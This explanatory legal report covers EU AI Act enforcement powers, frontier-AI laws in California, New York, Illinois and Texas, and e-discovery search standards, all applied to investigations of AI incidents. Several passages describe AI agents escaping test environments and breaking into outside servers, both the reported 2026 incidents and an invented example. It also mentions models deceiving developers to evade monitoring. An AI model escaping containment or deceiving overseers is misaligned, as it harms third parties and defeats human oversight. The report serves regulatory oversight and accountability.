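Articles 91 and 92 cover models. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 created a second set of powers for some of the products built on models, which the Act calls AI systems. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

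The new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office sole charge of two groups of systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or corporate group that made the model, such as a chatbot that OpenAI builds on an OpenAI model. National authorities would generally supervise a hospital chatbot that another company builds on the same model. The second group is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act.

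The first group has exceptions, including systems related to certain regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and some uses by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

Article 75a lets the AI Office ask for information about the systems it supervises, either by "simple request", which the recipient may ignore, or by decision, which the recipient must answer. A decision has to mention the right to a review by the Court of Justice. If the recipient does not answer a decision, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which is up to about €1.4 million a day for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover.

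| Power | Developer of a general-purpose model (Articles 91 and 92) | Operator of a system in the AI Office's charge (Article 75a) |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Binding from the start | Voluntary if a simple request, binding if a decision |
| Technical access | Access to the model for an evaluation | Access to the system, with explanations |
| Inspection of offices | Not provided for | Remote or on site, at premises in the EU |
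| Order to keep records | Not provided for | All data and documents needed to assess compliance |

During an inspection, officials can enter business premises, examine and copy records in any medium, seal rooms and files, and question staff and record their answers. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, using police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether it is necessary or ask to see the AI Office's file.

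These inspections are limited to Europe, so officials could enter the European offices of OpenAI and Anthropic but not their San Francisco headquarters. The rules cover records stored on any medium, which may let officials examine files held in the United States that European staff can open from their desks, but the article is unclear on this.

The order to keep records could matter more in practice, because developers delete logs on a schedule. But if an agent escaped from an internal test, the AI Office would first have to show that the agent was one of the systems it supervises. A test agent that the developer never offered to anyone may not qualify, and Article 91 contains no equivalent order to keep records.

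### What the Commission has asked for since August 2026

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compel them to answer. Foo quoted officials saying so in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* on 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect.

The first RFIs probably went out by 26 August, though sources disagree on the date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests that day, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported Virkkunen's confirmation that the Commission had used its powers "this week". Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports a Commission announcement on 1 September. The 29th was a Saturday, and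 AFP mentions that Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq's date may be that of her post.

Mondaq describes two sets of questions. The first, on safety, covered how developers protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the developers monitor them after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

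The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said some developers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The incidents were discussed more explicitly in the autumn. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to makers of the most advanced models and included a question about whether those models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

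On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic the questions about incidents that Virkkunen described to reporters in Lisbon. According to ECO, it also asked which models had behaved unexpectedly. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents.

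KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies came on 24 November. If those replies answered the November questions, the companies had 18 days, compared with the 45 that FTC staff usually allow for a 6(b) order. The dates don't fit perfectly, since Bloomberg's sources say the Commission made its approach about the incidents in October.

The Commission has not announced the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect in December or January. Opening proceedings would give it few new ways to obtain records, since it can already request information and evaluate models. Doing so would mainly show that the Commission was considering a fine.

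### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU, but not to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exclusion puts the summer's tests out of the Commission's reach. If the models were unreleased, as Curi reported, the wording seems to support their argument.

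Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies.

The interpretation is hard to reconcile with the Act's definitions. Placing a model on the market means supplying it commercially for the first time, and an agent that breaks into a server is not being supplied to anyone. The exclusion's exception for testing in real-world conditions does not seem to help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and a breakout is something the testers did not intend.

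The Commission could instead rely on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's *development* as well as its release or use. Bloomberg's sources make this argument, saying that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some duties clearly begin before release. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

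The companies could reply that Article 2 limits the whole Act, including Article 55, and that the duty to assess development risk applies only to models that reach the market. The Article 55 argument is therefore strongest if the developer later released the tested model, or a version of it, in the EU. The Commission could then argue that the developer had released a model without properly assessing a danger it had found in its own tests.

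The Commission has a stronger case for demanding records than for imposing fines over the incidents themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic sell other models in the EU and must assess those models' risks. Transcripts from a failed test could show whether a released model has the same weakness, or whether the company's safeguards work as it has told the AI Office. They could therefore be "necessary" for assessing compliance even if the test was exempt. That argument would be weaker for an experimental model that has little in common with anything on the market.

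A developer could refuse to answer on the ground that the Act does not apply, but it would risk a fine. The Court of Justice would decide who was right only if the developer challenged that fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's questions, so neither has yet tested this argument.

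## What do US state laws make developers keep and hand over?

State laws give officials regular summaries from AI developers but little access to the records behind them. California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the largest models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. Texas requires no filings but lists what its attorney general may request after a complaint. None of the four laws requires developers to keep transcripts, agent logs or staff chat. To get those, an attorney general would usually rely on the subpoena power that states use against any business they suspect of deceiving consumers.

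### Which developers and incidents the laws cover

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. Every company that trains such a model has some basic duties, but most of the paperwork requirements apply to large frontier developers. These are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

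A company that only hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law therefore does not require a cloud company that only hosts a model to keep its customer's logs. Models below the computing threshold also fall outside the definition, however capable they are. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, developers to report incidents involving those models.

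All three states use the same narrow definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. Catastrophic means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
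- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke the behaviour.

If the invented developer's break-in in June hurt nobody and did only modest damage, the developer would probably owe none of these states an incident report unless the agents had also deceived it. It would need to read the transcripts to know whether they had. The real breakouts of 2026 may have fallen outside the reporting rules for the same reason. Also, only California's law, of the three, was in force when they happened.

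### California: summaries every three months

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

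Other documents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from California's public records law. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Every three months, a large developer must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It may choose a different reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. Because the duty is to summarise "any" assessment, a developer that made none in a given quarter arguably has nothing to send. But its framework must explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the state can penalise a developer that ignores its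 own framework.

SB 53 sets only one retention period. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute does not specify when the five years begin, though the natural reading is that they begin at publication.

If the invented developer publishes its framework but blacks out the paragraph on the score at which a model counts as dangerous at hacking, it must keep that paragraph. It does not have to keep the test results it compared with the score, because they were never part of the published document.

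SB 53 does not entitle any official to see a redacted paragraph on request. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives neither the power to demand records.

SB 53's whistleblower rules may create more useful evidence than its filing rules. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns, send whoever raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and share the concerns and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This creates dated records of what senior people were told, but the law doesn't say how long developers must keep them.

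### New York: a shorter deadline and a new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) follows California on frameworks, release reports and the five-year retention of unredacted information.

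Its incident deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has. If engineers have those facts by 9 a.m. on a Monday and the company's lawyers confirm their view on Wednesday, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The developer must therefore be able to show who knew what and when. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises staff to record when the facts became known, who assessed them, and when the company decided whether to report.

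The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must also send it quarterly summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the department's guidance, each summary is due within 30 days of the quarter's end, according to National Law Review. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, which California does not require.

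New York exempts the summaries from its public records law, but DIGIT can share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. A developer should assume that any later investigator will have its summaries and compare them with its internal assessments.

A large developer must also register with a disclosure statement that lists its names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. The contacts are responsible for receiving inquiries from the office and other government bodies, but the Act does not require the developer to answer those inquiries and does not let the office demand documents.

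That could change without a new statute, because the Act lets DIGIT adopt rules and lists further reporting on what follows a critical safety incident as one possibility. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state-university research centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

### What New York dropped

The version that Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have given investigators far more information. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to record, as and when reasonably possible, the specific tests and results used in its safety assessments, in enough detail for an outsider to replicate the testing procedure. It had to keep the record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

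A replicable record of an AI agent test would probably include the task instructions, the tools the agent could use, the scoring rules and the network settings. In the June example, those settings would include the one that left the test environment connected to the internet. The duty might not have covered every transcript, since an outsider can repeat a test without reading those from the first run.

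The amendment removed this duty and several related provisions.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Keep replicable details and results for deployment plus five years | No duty |
| Unredacted safety documents | Keep for deployment plus five years, with the dates of revisions | Keep the redacted information for five years |
| Officials' access to the safety protocol | On request, with redactions only where federal law requires them | No right of access |
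| Incidents to report | Also included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this clearly showed a higher risk of critical harm | The four situations that California uses |
| Models used only inside the company | "Deploy" included the developer's own use, apart from training and evaluation | Quarterly summaries of any risk assessment |

The old incident definition could have covered the June break-in if the break-in was clear evidence of a higher risk of mass harm. The old definition of deployment might also have extended the test-record duty to a model the developer used for its own coding and never released.

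The amendment brought New York's law closer to California's and added the quarterly summaries, registration and DIGIT's power to make rules. For investigators, though, it looks like a net loss. A summary is hard to check without the tests behind it, and nothing in the amended Act would stop a developer from deleting its test results the day after filing one. Other duties might prevent this, including the duty to preserve records once the developer expects an inquiry. The ten-year rule in the EU's Code of Practice would also require companies that have signed it to keep descriptions of the tests.

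Some summaries of the RAISE Act list duties that it does not contain. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists a yearly independent audit, but neither the December text nor the amended text requires such an audit.

### Illinois: what the auditor sees from 2028

Illinois is the state that requires an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2027, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Large developers must also send the agency quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments and file a disclosure statement every year. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028.

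The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's section on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and truthful statements.

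The auditor must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The statute does not otherwise list these materials or specify who decides what is necessary. In practice, an auditor would need evaluation reports, release approvals and records of how staff handled incidents to judge whether the developer followed its own framework. If the developer promised in its framework to run cyber tests without internet access, the auditor would also need the network settings for at least a sample of tests.

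Developers can require the auditor to work on their premises and can limit note-taking, copying and the removal of material. These limits protect trade secrets, but they could leave the auditor with little evidence to show an official who later asks how it reached its conclusion. The Act requires audits consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, under which auditors are normally expected to document their evidence, so auditors may resist the strictest limits.

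The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methodology and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. It must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Read literally, "a frontier model" could mean any of the developer's frontier models, in which case the five years would begin only after it had withdrawn them all.

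DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the agency or the attorney general obtains them. The legislature evidently expected that officials might get them another way, most obviously through an ordinary subpoena.

### Texas: a list of questions

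The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in Texas, regardless of the size of the model or company. It bans a few practices, mostly when they are intentional, such as designing a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. It does not require developers to file anything with the state, and its chapter on these bans does not set a retention period for records.

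Consumers can complain to the attorney general through a website. If a complaint alleges a violation, the attorney general may send a civil investigative demand to the person it names. One complaint is enough, without reasonable suspicion that anyone broke the law, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* explains. Section 552.103 lists what the attorney general may request:

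1. a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits;
2. a description of the type of data used to program or train it;
3. a high-level description of the categories of data it processes as inputs;
4. a high-level description of its outputs;
5. any metrics the company uses to evaluate its performance;
6. any known limitations;
7. a high-level description of monitoring after deployment and of user safeguards;
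8. any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation.

A developer could answer most of the first seven items from documents it has already written for customers. "Any known limitations" is harder to answer, because engineers, support staff and outside testers may each know of different ones. The eighth item could cover transcripts and internal messages if the attorney general can show why the investigation needs them.

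TRAIGA uses the procedure in section 15.10 of the Texas business code, which governs antitrust demands. A 2021 Texas bill that reprints the section indicates that it covers material in a person's possession, custody or control. Texas demands can therefore raise the same questions about contractors' records as federal ones.

TRAIGA has no retention rule, but a developer that deletes its test records may lose a defence. A company is not liable if it discovered the violation itself through testing, including red-team testing, and it would need records to prove that. It also has 60 days after a notice of violation to fix the problem and send the attorney general a written statement with supporting documents. The attorney general cannot seek civil penalties over an undeployed system, so a breakout by an unreleased test model would probably carry no penalty under TRAIGA.

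### The older subpoena power

State attorneys general can also get records without using these AI laws. Each state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and attorneys general can generally demand documents, written answers and testimony before deciding whether to sue. Texas, for example, has a separate civil investigative demand for consumer cases, in the same code as its ban on deceptive trade practices (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 17.61*). In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general subpoena a business over repeated fraud or illegality.

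The newer laws in California, New York and Illinois leave these powers in place. Each provides that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. An attorney general who doubts a developer's quarterly summary could therefore subpoena the assessment it summarizes, and probably the test results too, if the developer still has them.

A consumer-protection subpoena has no computing threshold, and the attorney general does not need to show that an incident killed or injured anyone. But, as with the FTC, the records must be relevant to possible deception or another violation that the office can pursue. For the June break-in, an attorney general might ask for the developer's public claims about its test safeguards and for the tickets and messages that show whether those claims were true.

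Subpoenas of this kind are often confidential. A group of attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, but they may not have subpoenaed the company first, because an attorney general can build a complaint from users' accounts, news reports and the company's advertising. It is unclear how many internal records OpenAI had already given those states. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, National Law Review reports, so demands to developers there may become more common.

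### Does federal law override the state laws?

No federal measure appears to have overridden these laws as of early December 2026. According to Mondaq, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not cancel state statutes. A court would have to block them, or Congress would have to pass a law that displaces them. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, is a discussion draft from June and has no legal force. In November, New York was still telling developers to register by 1 January.

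All three frontier-model laws let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own. SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

California and New York would accept a federal substitute only for their incident reporting requirements. A developer that used this option would have to send New York copies of its federal reports. California's text has no such requirement, so the state might never receive them. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule also required independent audits.

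### The four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Texas TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 1 January 2026 |
| Regular filings with the state by large developers | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments every three months | The same summaries; disclosure statement every two years | The same summaries; yearly disclosure statement; yearly redacted audit report from 2028 | None |
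| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | None |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | None |
| Records to keep | Unredacted information behind published redactions, five years | Unredacted information behind published redactions, five years | The same, plus the unredacted audit report for deployment plus five years | No period set |
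| What an official may demand under the law itself | Nothing specified | Nothing specified, though DIGIT may add reporting rules | The redacted audit report | The eight listed items, after a complaint |

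## How is the adequacy of a search judged?

US courts expect a company to make a reasonable inquiry, in proportion to what is at stake, but not to find every record. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether an AI developer searched hard enough to answer a regulator, so the guidance below comes from ordinary lawsuits, merger reviews and competition cases.

### The legal standard

In federal lawsuits, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits the exchange of evidence to relevant, non-privileged material that is "proportional to the needs of the case". A judge considers the importance of the issues, the money in dispute, which side has better access to the information, each side's resources, how much the material would help to resolve the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Under Rule 26(g), a lawyer (or a party without one) signs each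 response, certifying that they first made a "reasonable inquiry". In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), an early ruling that approved the use of software to sort documents, Judge Andrew Peck wrote that the rules do not require perfection.

Suppose the invented developer, whose agents logged in to another company's server in June, has backup copies of its staff chat that would cost $300,000 to restore. If its live chat system still holds the same messages, a judge would probably not make it restore the backups. But if an engineer had deleted a week of messages from the live system, the backups might be the only evidence of when staff first knew about the break-in. The cost would then seem much more reasonable, particularly if the break-in had shut down the other company.

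Rule 26 does not directly govern a civil investigative demand (CID), because the FTC sends one before any lawsuit. The certificate sent with the documents covers everything the demand requires, and the statute does not qualify this with the words "reasonable inquiry". If the FTC asks a judge to enforce a CID, the judge starts by asking, under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the demand is too vague, and whether the information is reasonably relevant. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court added that a company objecting to the burden must show that compliance threatens to seriously disrupt its normal business. A large AI developer would find that harder to show than that a request is disproportionate under Rule 26.

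Those two cases concern how much the FTC may ask for. How thoroughly the company must search is mostly a matter for negotiation with FTC staff. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Tips For Managing the Response to an FTC Civil Investigative Demand*, staff tend to be flexible because they know that going to court would delay the documents. They may accept a shorter time period, or replace "all documents" with documents "sufficient to describe" an issue, sometimes on condition that they can ask for more later. The law firm suggests offering the easiest material by the original deadline and the rest in instalments about 30 days apart. A developer should get any such agreement in writing, since its certificate would otherwise still cover everything in the original demand.

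The EU standard looks stricter than the American one but is probably close to it. A developer that answers a request for information (RFI) must answer completely, and the AI Act does not mention a reasonable search. But Article 101 allows a fine for an incomplete answer only if the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", and deciding whether it was negligent probably means asking whether a careful developer would have found the missing record. The main difference is that the Act has no procedure for agreeing in advance that a narrower search is enough.

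The wording of an answer also matters. A developer that replies "four" when the Commission asks how many incidents occurred is wrong if there was a fifth. It can defend its answer if it instead replies that it found four and describes the systems and dates it searched.

### The choices behind a search

The table shows how each choice in a search could go wrong in the June example, and what the developer could write down at the time.

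| Choice | What could go wrong | Record worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| People and systems | The list leaves out the network monitor | Every source considered, with the reason for each exclusion |
| Dates | The search starts on 1 June, but an engineer opened the internet connection in March | The reason for each date, and any agreement with the regulator |
| Search terms | Staff used a nickname for the incident that is not on the list | Each version of the list, with the number of hits per term |
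| Software | The team trains a classifier on emails and then uses it on logs | The version, settings and training examples |
| Human review | Reviewers disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident | The written instructions and the results of quality checks |
| Unreadable files | The search tool skips an encrypted archive | A list of the files that would not open, and what the team did about each |

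An investigator who finds that a document is missing will want to know whether the company made a sensible choice that turned out badly or was careless. Notes made at the time are much better evidence of this than a lawyer's memory a year later.

Companies often try to limit the number of custodians because each one adds cost, but they need evidence to support the limit. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a federal lawsuit in Chicago over chicken prices, Agri Stats, which compiles data for the chicken industry, asked the court to exempt it from searching custodians' files. The judge refused (Gilbert, 2018). According to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Court Denies Defendant's Motion for Protective Order in Broiler Chicken Case*, the company had not shown that the burden or cost made the files hard to reach, and the judge thought the plaintiffs had good reason to ask for them anyway.

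Another order in the same case, *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018), set out how the two sides would negotiate search terms. The producing side was to propose the first list, including synonyms and common spellings, and the requesting side then had 12 days to suggest changes. If the producing side objected to a suggested term, it had eight days to support the objection, for instance by estimating how many relevant and irrelevant documents the term would add. The requesting side could propose more terms once, several months later, when it would have seen some of the documents and would know which words the staff used.

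The order also required companies to disclose their search software, its version, and the words it ignored. Many search tools skip common words such as "not" and "for", so a search for "not good for us" might become a search for "good" and "us". Companies also had to do their best to explain whether the tool could search for numbers, which characters it ignored, and how it handled misspellings. These settings matter when searching an AI developer's logs, because the useful evidence may be an internet address, a file path or a model's version number.

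### When the regulator writes the search terms

In a competition investigation, the European Commission made Meta search for phrases including "not good for us". The dispute is a useful guide to what the Commission might do if it thinks an AI developer has not searched thoroughly enough.

In March 2019 the Commission sent Meta more than 100 questions about its use of data and requested internal documents. Meta ran keyword searches it chose itself, and its outside lawyers reviewed the results for relevance (General Court of the European Union, *Order of the President of the General Court*, 2020). Meta submitted only a handful of documents, though the Commission had expected many more (Alessi, *T-451/20*, 2026). The Commission had some basis for its suspicion, because a UK parliamentary committee had already published Meta's leaked internal documents.

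In November 2019 the Commission ordered Meta to hand over every document since January 2013 that certain staff had written or received and that contained certain words. It reused Meta's search terms for some of these staff, and for the others it wrote new ones based on the leaked documents and Meta's earlier answers. After Meta objected, the Commission refined the terms, cut the number of staff covered from 58 to three, and issued a new order in May 2020. The possible penalty for not complying was €8 million a day.

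The new order still covered 729,417 documents. Other search terms included "big question", "for free" and "shut down", and the Commission admitted that some of the results would be irrelevant. Meta handed over 645,459 documents but resisted producing the other 83,958, which it said included letters to doctors, papers about wills and details of executives' personal security. *EU General Court Rules on Protection of Private Data in Competition Investigations* (Jalabert-Doury and Wilks, 2023) gives higher figures of 2,500 search terms and more than a million documents, possibly because it includes a parallel order about Facebook Marketplace, the company's classified advertising service.

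In October 2020 the president of the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, suspended the order until the Commission set up a separate procedure for sensitive personal documents unrelated to Meta's business. A few members of the investigating team would view these in a virtual data room, with Meta's lawyers present, before choosing which to add to the case file.

Meta lost the main case in May 2023. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), the test was whether the Commission could reasonably suppose, when it made the request, that the information might help it decide whether Meta had broken the competition rules. Alessi notes that the Commission did not have to justify each search term separately.

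Meta argued that nobody could reasonably attack every search term one by one, and offered some terms as examples of a wider problem. The General Court reviewed only the terms that Meta had named in its application and presumed that the rest were valid. Even if a named term had been too vague, the court would have cancelled only that one. A company that receives a list of search terms therefore needs to run each term early, count the irrelevant results, and object to the bad terms by name.

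Meta appealed, arguing in grounds published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, that the search terms were bound to bring in an overwhelming majority of irrelevant documents. At a hearing in November 2025 it accused the investigators of "draining an ocean to catch a fish" (Crofts, 2025, *Meta asks EU's top court to overturn ‘aberrant’ info demands*). In February 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that the court dismiss the appeal. He accepted that the terms had brought in many irrelevant documents but thought that whether a request was necessary could not be judged on numbers alone (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*). His opinion does not bind the judges, who do not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

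The case arose under EU competition rules, which let the Commission demand "all necessary information". Article 91 of the AI Act also limits the additional information the Commission can request to what is necessary, so a court might well apply the same loose test, though none has yet. Under that test, if an AI developer sent a thin set of documents about an incident, the Commission could name three of its executives and request their documents containing any of a list of words. Meta could go to court before handing over the disputed documents because the Commission had issued a formal decision. The AI Act does not describe an Article 91 request as a decision, so a developer may find it harder to challenge one before complying.

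### Software-assisted review

Even a good set of search terms can leave a company with millions of documents to read. Lawyers often sort them with software, a process called technology-assisted review. In the usual method, reviewers mark some documents as responsive or not responsive, and the software learns from those decisions and scores the rest. In a common version called continuous active learning, reviewers keep reading the highest-scoring documents, and each decision updates the scores. They stop when new batches contain few responsive documents and leave the rest unread. Some teams now give a large language model written instructions instead of training examples.

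US merger reviews show most clearly what regulators ask about this software. When companies plan a large merger, the FTC or the Justice Department can send them a long demand for documents, known as a second request. Both agencies publish model second requests. Between them, these require a company that uses review software to describe how the software picks out responsive documents and how the company trained it and checked the results. They also call for statistics on the quality of the review, including recall, the share of all responsive records that the search found.

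A company that uses keywords instead may have to supply its proposed terms, a list of the words in its files with their frequencies, and a glossary of internal jargon and code words. The glossary could be the most useful to an outsider, because an FTC lawyer is unlikely to guess that the invented developer's engineers call their test network "the aquarium".

The October 2026 demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are part of a consumer protection investigation, for which the FTC uses different forms, so they might not ask about review software. In its 2025 order to chatbot companies, the FTC offered a separate meeting for people who understood the company's data systems and retrieval methods. A developer with unusual records, such as agent transcripts, would benefit a lot from bringing an engineer to such a meeting.

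### Measuring a search

Besides recall and elusion (the share of records set aside that were responsive), lawyers measure a search by its precision, the share of records marked responsive that actually are.

Suppose the invented developer collects 1,000,000 files. Its reviewers mark 100,000 as responsive, and a check shows that 80% of those are actually responsive. The developer then randomly samples 3,000 of the remaining 900,000 files, and a lawyer finds 30 responsive ones.

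| | Truly responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Set aside | about 9,000 | about 891,000 | 900,000 |

Precision is 80%. Elusion is 30 out of 3,000, or 1%. If 1% of all the files set aside are responsive, the search missed about 9,000. It found 80,000, which would make about 89,000 responsive files in total and recall about 90%.

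The figure of 9,000 is an estimate, because another sample of 3,000 might have contained 24 responsive files or 37. At 95% confidence, elusion is between about 0.64% and 1.36%, which means the search missed between about 5,800 and 12,200 files and recall is between roughly 87% and 93%. In practice the margin would be a little wider, since the 80% would also come from a sample.

A much worse search could have the same elusion. If the reviewers had marked only 10,000 files as responsive, with the same precision and 1% elusion, they would have found 8,000 responsive files and missed about 9,900. Recall would be about 45%.

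Improving precision often lowers recall, and vice versa. Meta's lawyers had filtered the first set of documents for relevance, which would have raised precision but allowed them to leave documents out. The Commission's later orders removed the filter. Within the files of three executives, it accepted many irrelevant documents to reduce the chance of missing a relevant one.

### The Broiler Chicken protocol

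The Broiler Chicken order of January 2018 shows how two sides can check a search together. Maura Grossman, a special master (an outside expert whom a judge appoints to manage part of a case), signed the order. It applied whether a company used software or had people read everything. A company that used software had to follow these steps once it believed it had found substantially all the responsive documents:

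1. Draw 500 random documents from those marked responsive, 500 from those a reviewer had rejected, and 2,000 from those the software had excluded and nobody had read.
2. Mix the 3,000 together and give them to a lawyer who knows the case, without revealing which group each came from or how anyone had marked it.
3. Estimate recall from the results.
4. Give the other side a table showing how the lawyer marked each document, with copies of any responsive documents that the company had missed and that were not privileged.
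5. Meet the other side to decide whether the review is finished, and ask the special master to decide if they disagree.

It matters that the check is blind, because a lawyer who knew a colleague had already rejected a document might be inclined to agree. A company that did not use software drew 2,500 documents from the rejected group instead.

The order describes recall of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, so the invented developer's 90% would look good. But the order also warns that a review can be adequate with lower recall or inadequate with higher recall, depending on how many documents it missed and what they were.

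Suppose 28 of the 30 missed files in the developer's sample were calendar invitations, and the other two were messages from an engineer warning that the test network was connected to the internet. Two out of 3,000 suggests about 600 such messages among the 900,000 files set aside. That estimate is very rough, but it would be a good reason to keep searching even if recall were high. Under the Broiler Chicken order, the company would continue its review and then repeat the check if needed.

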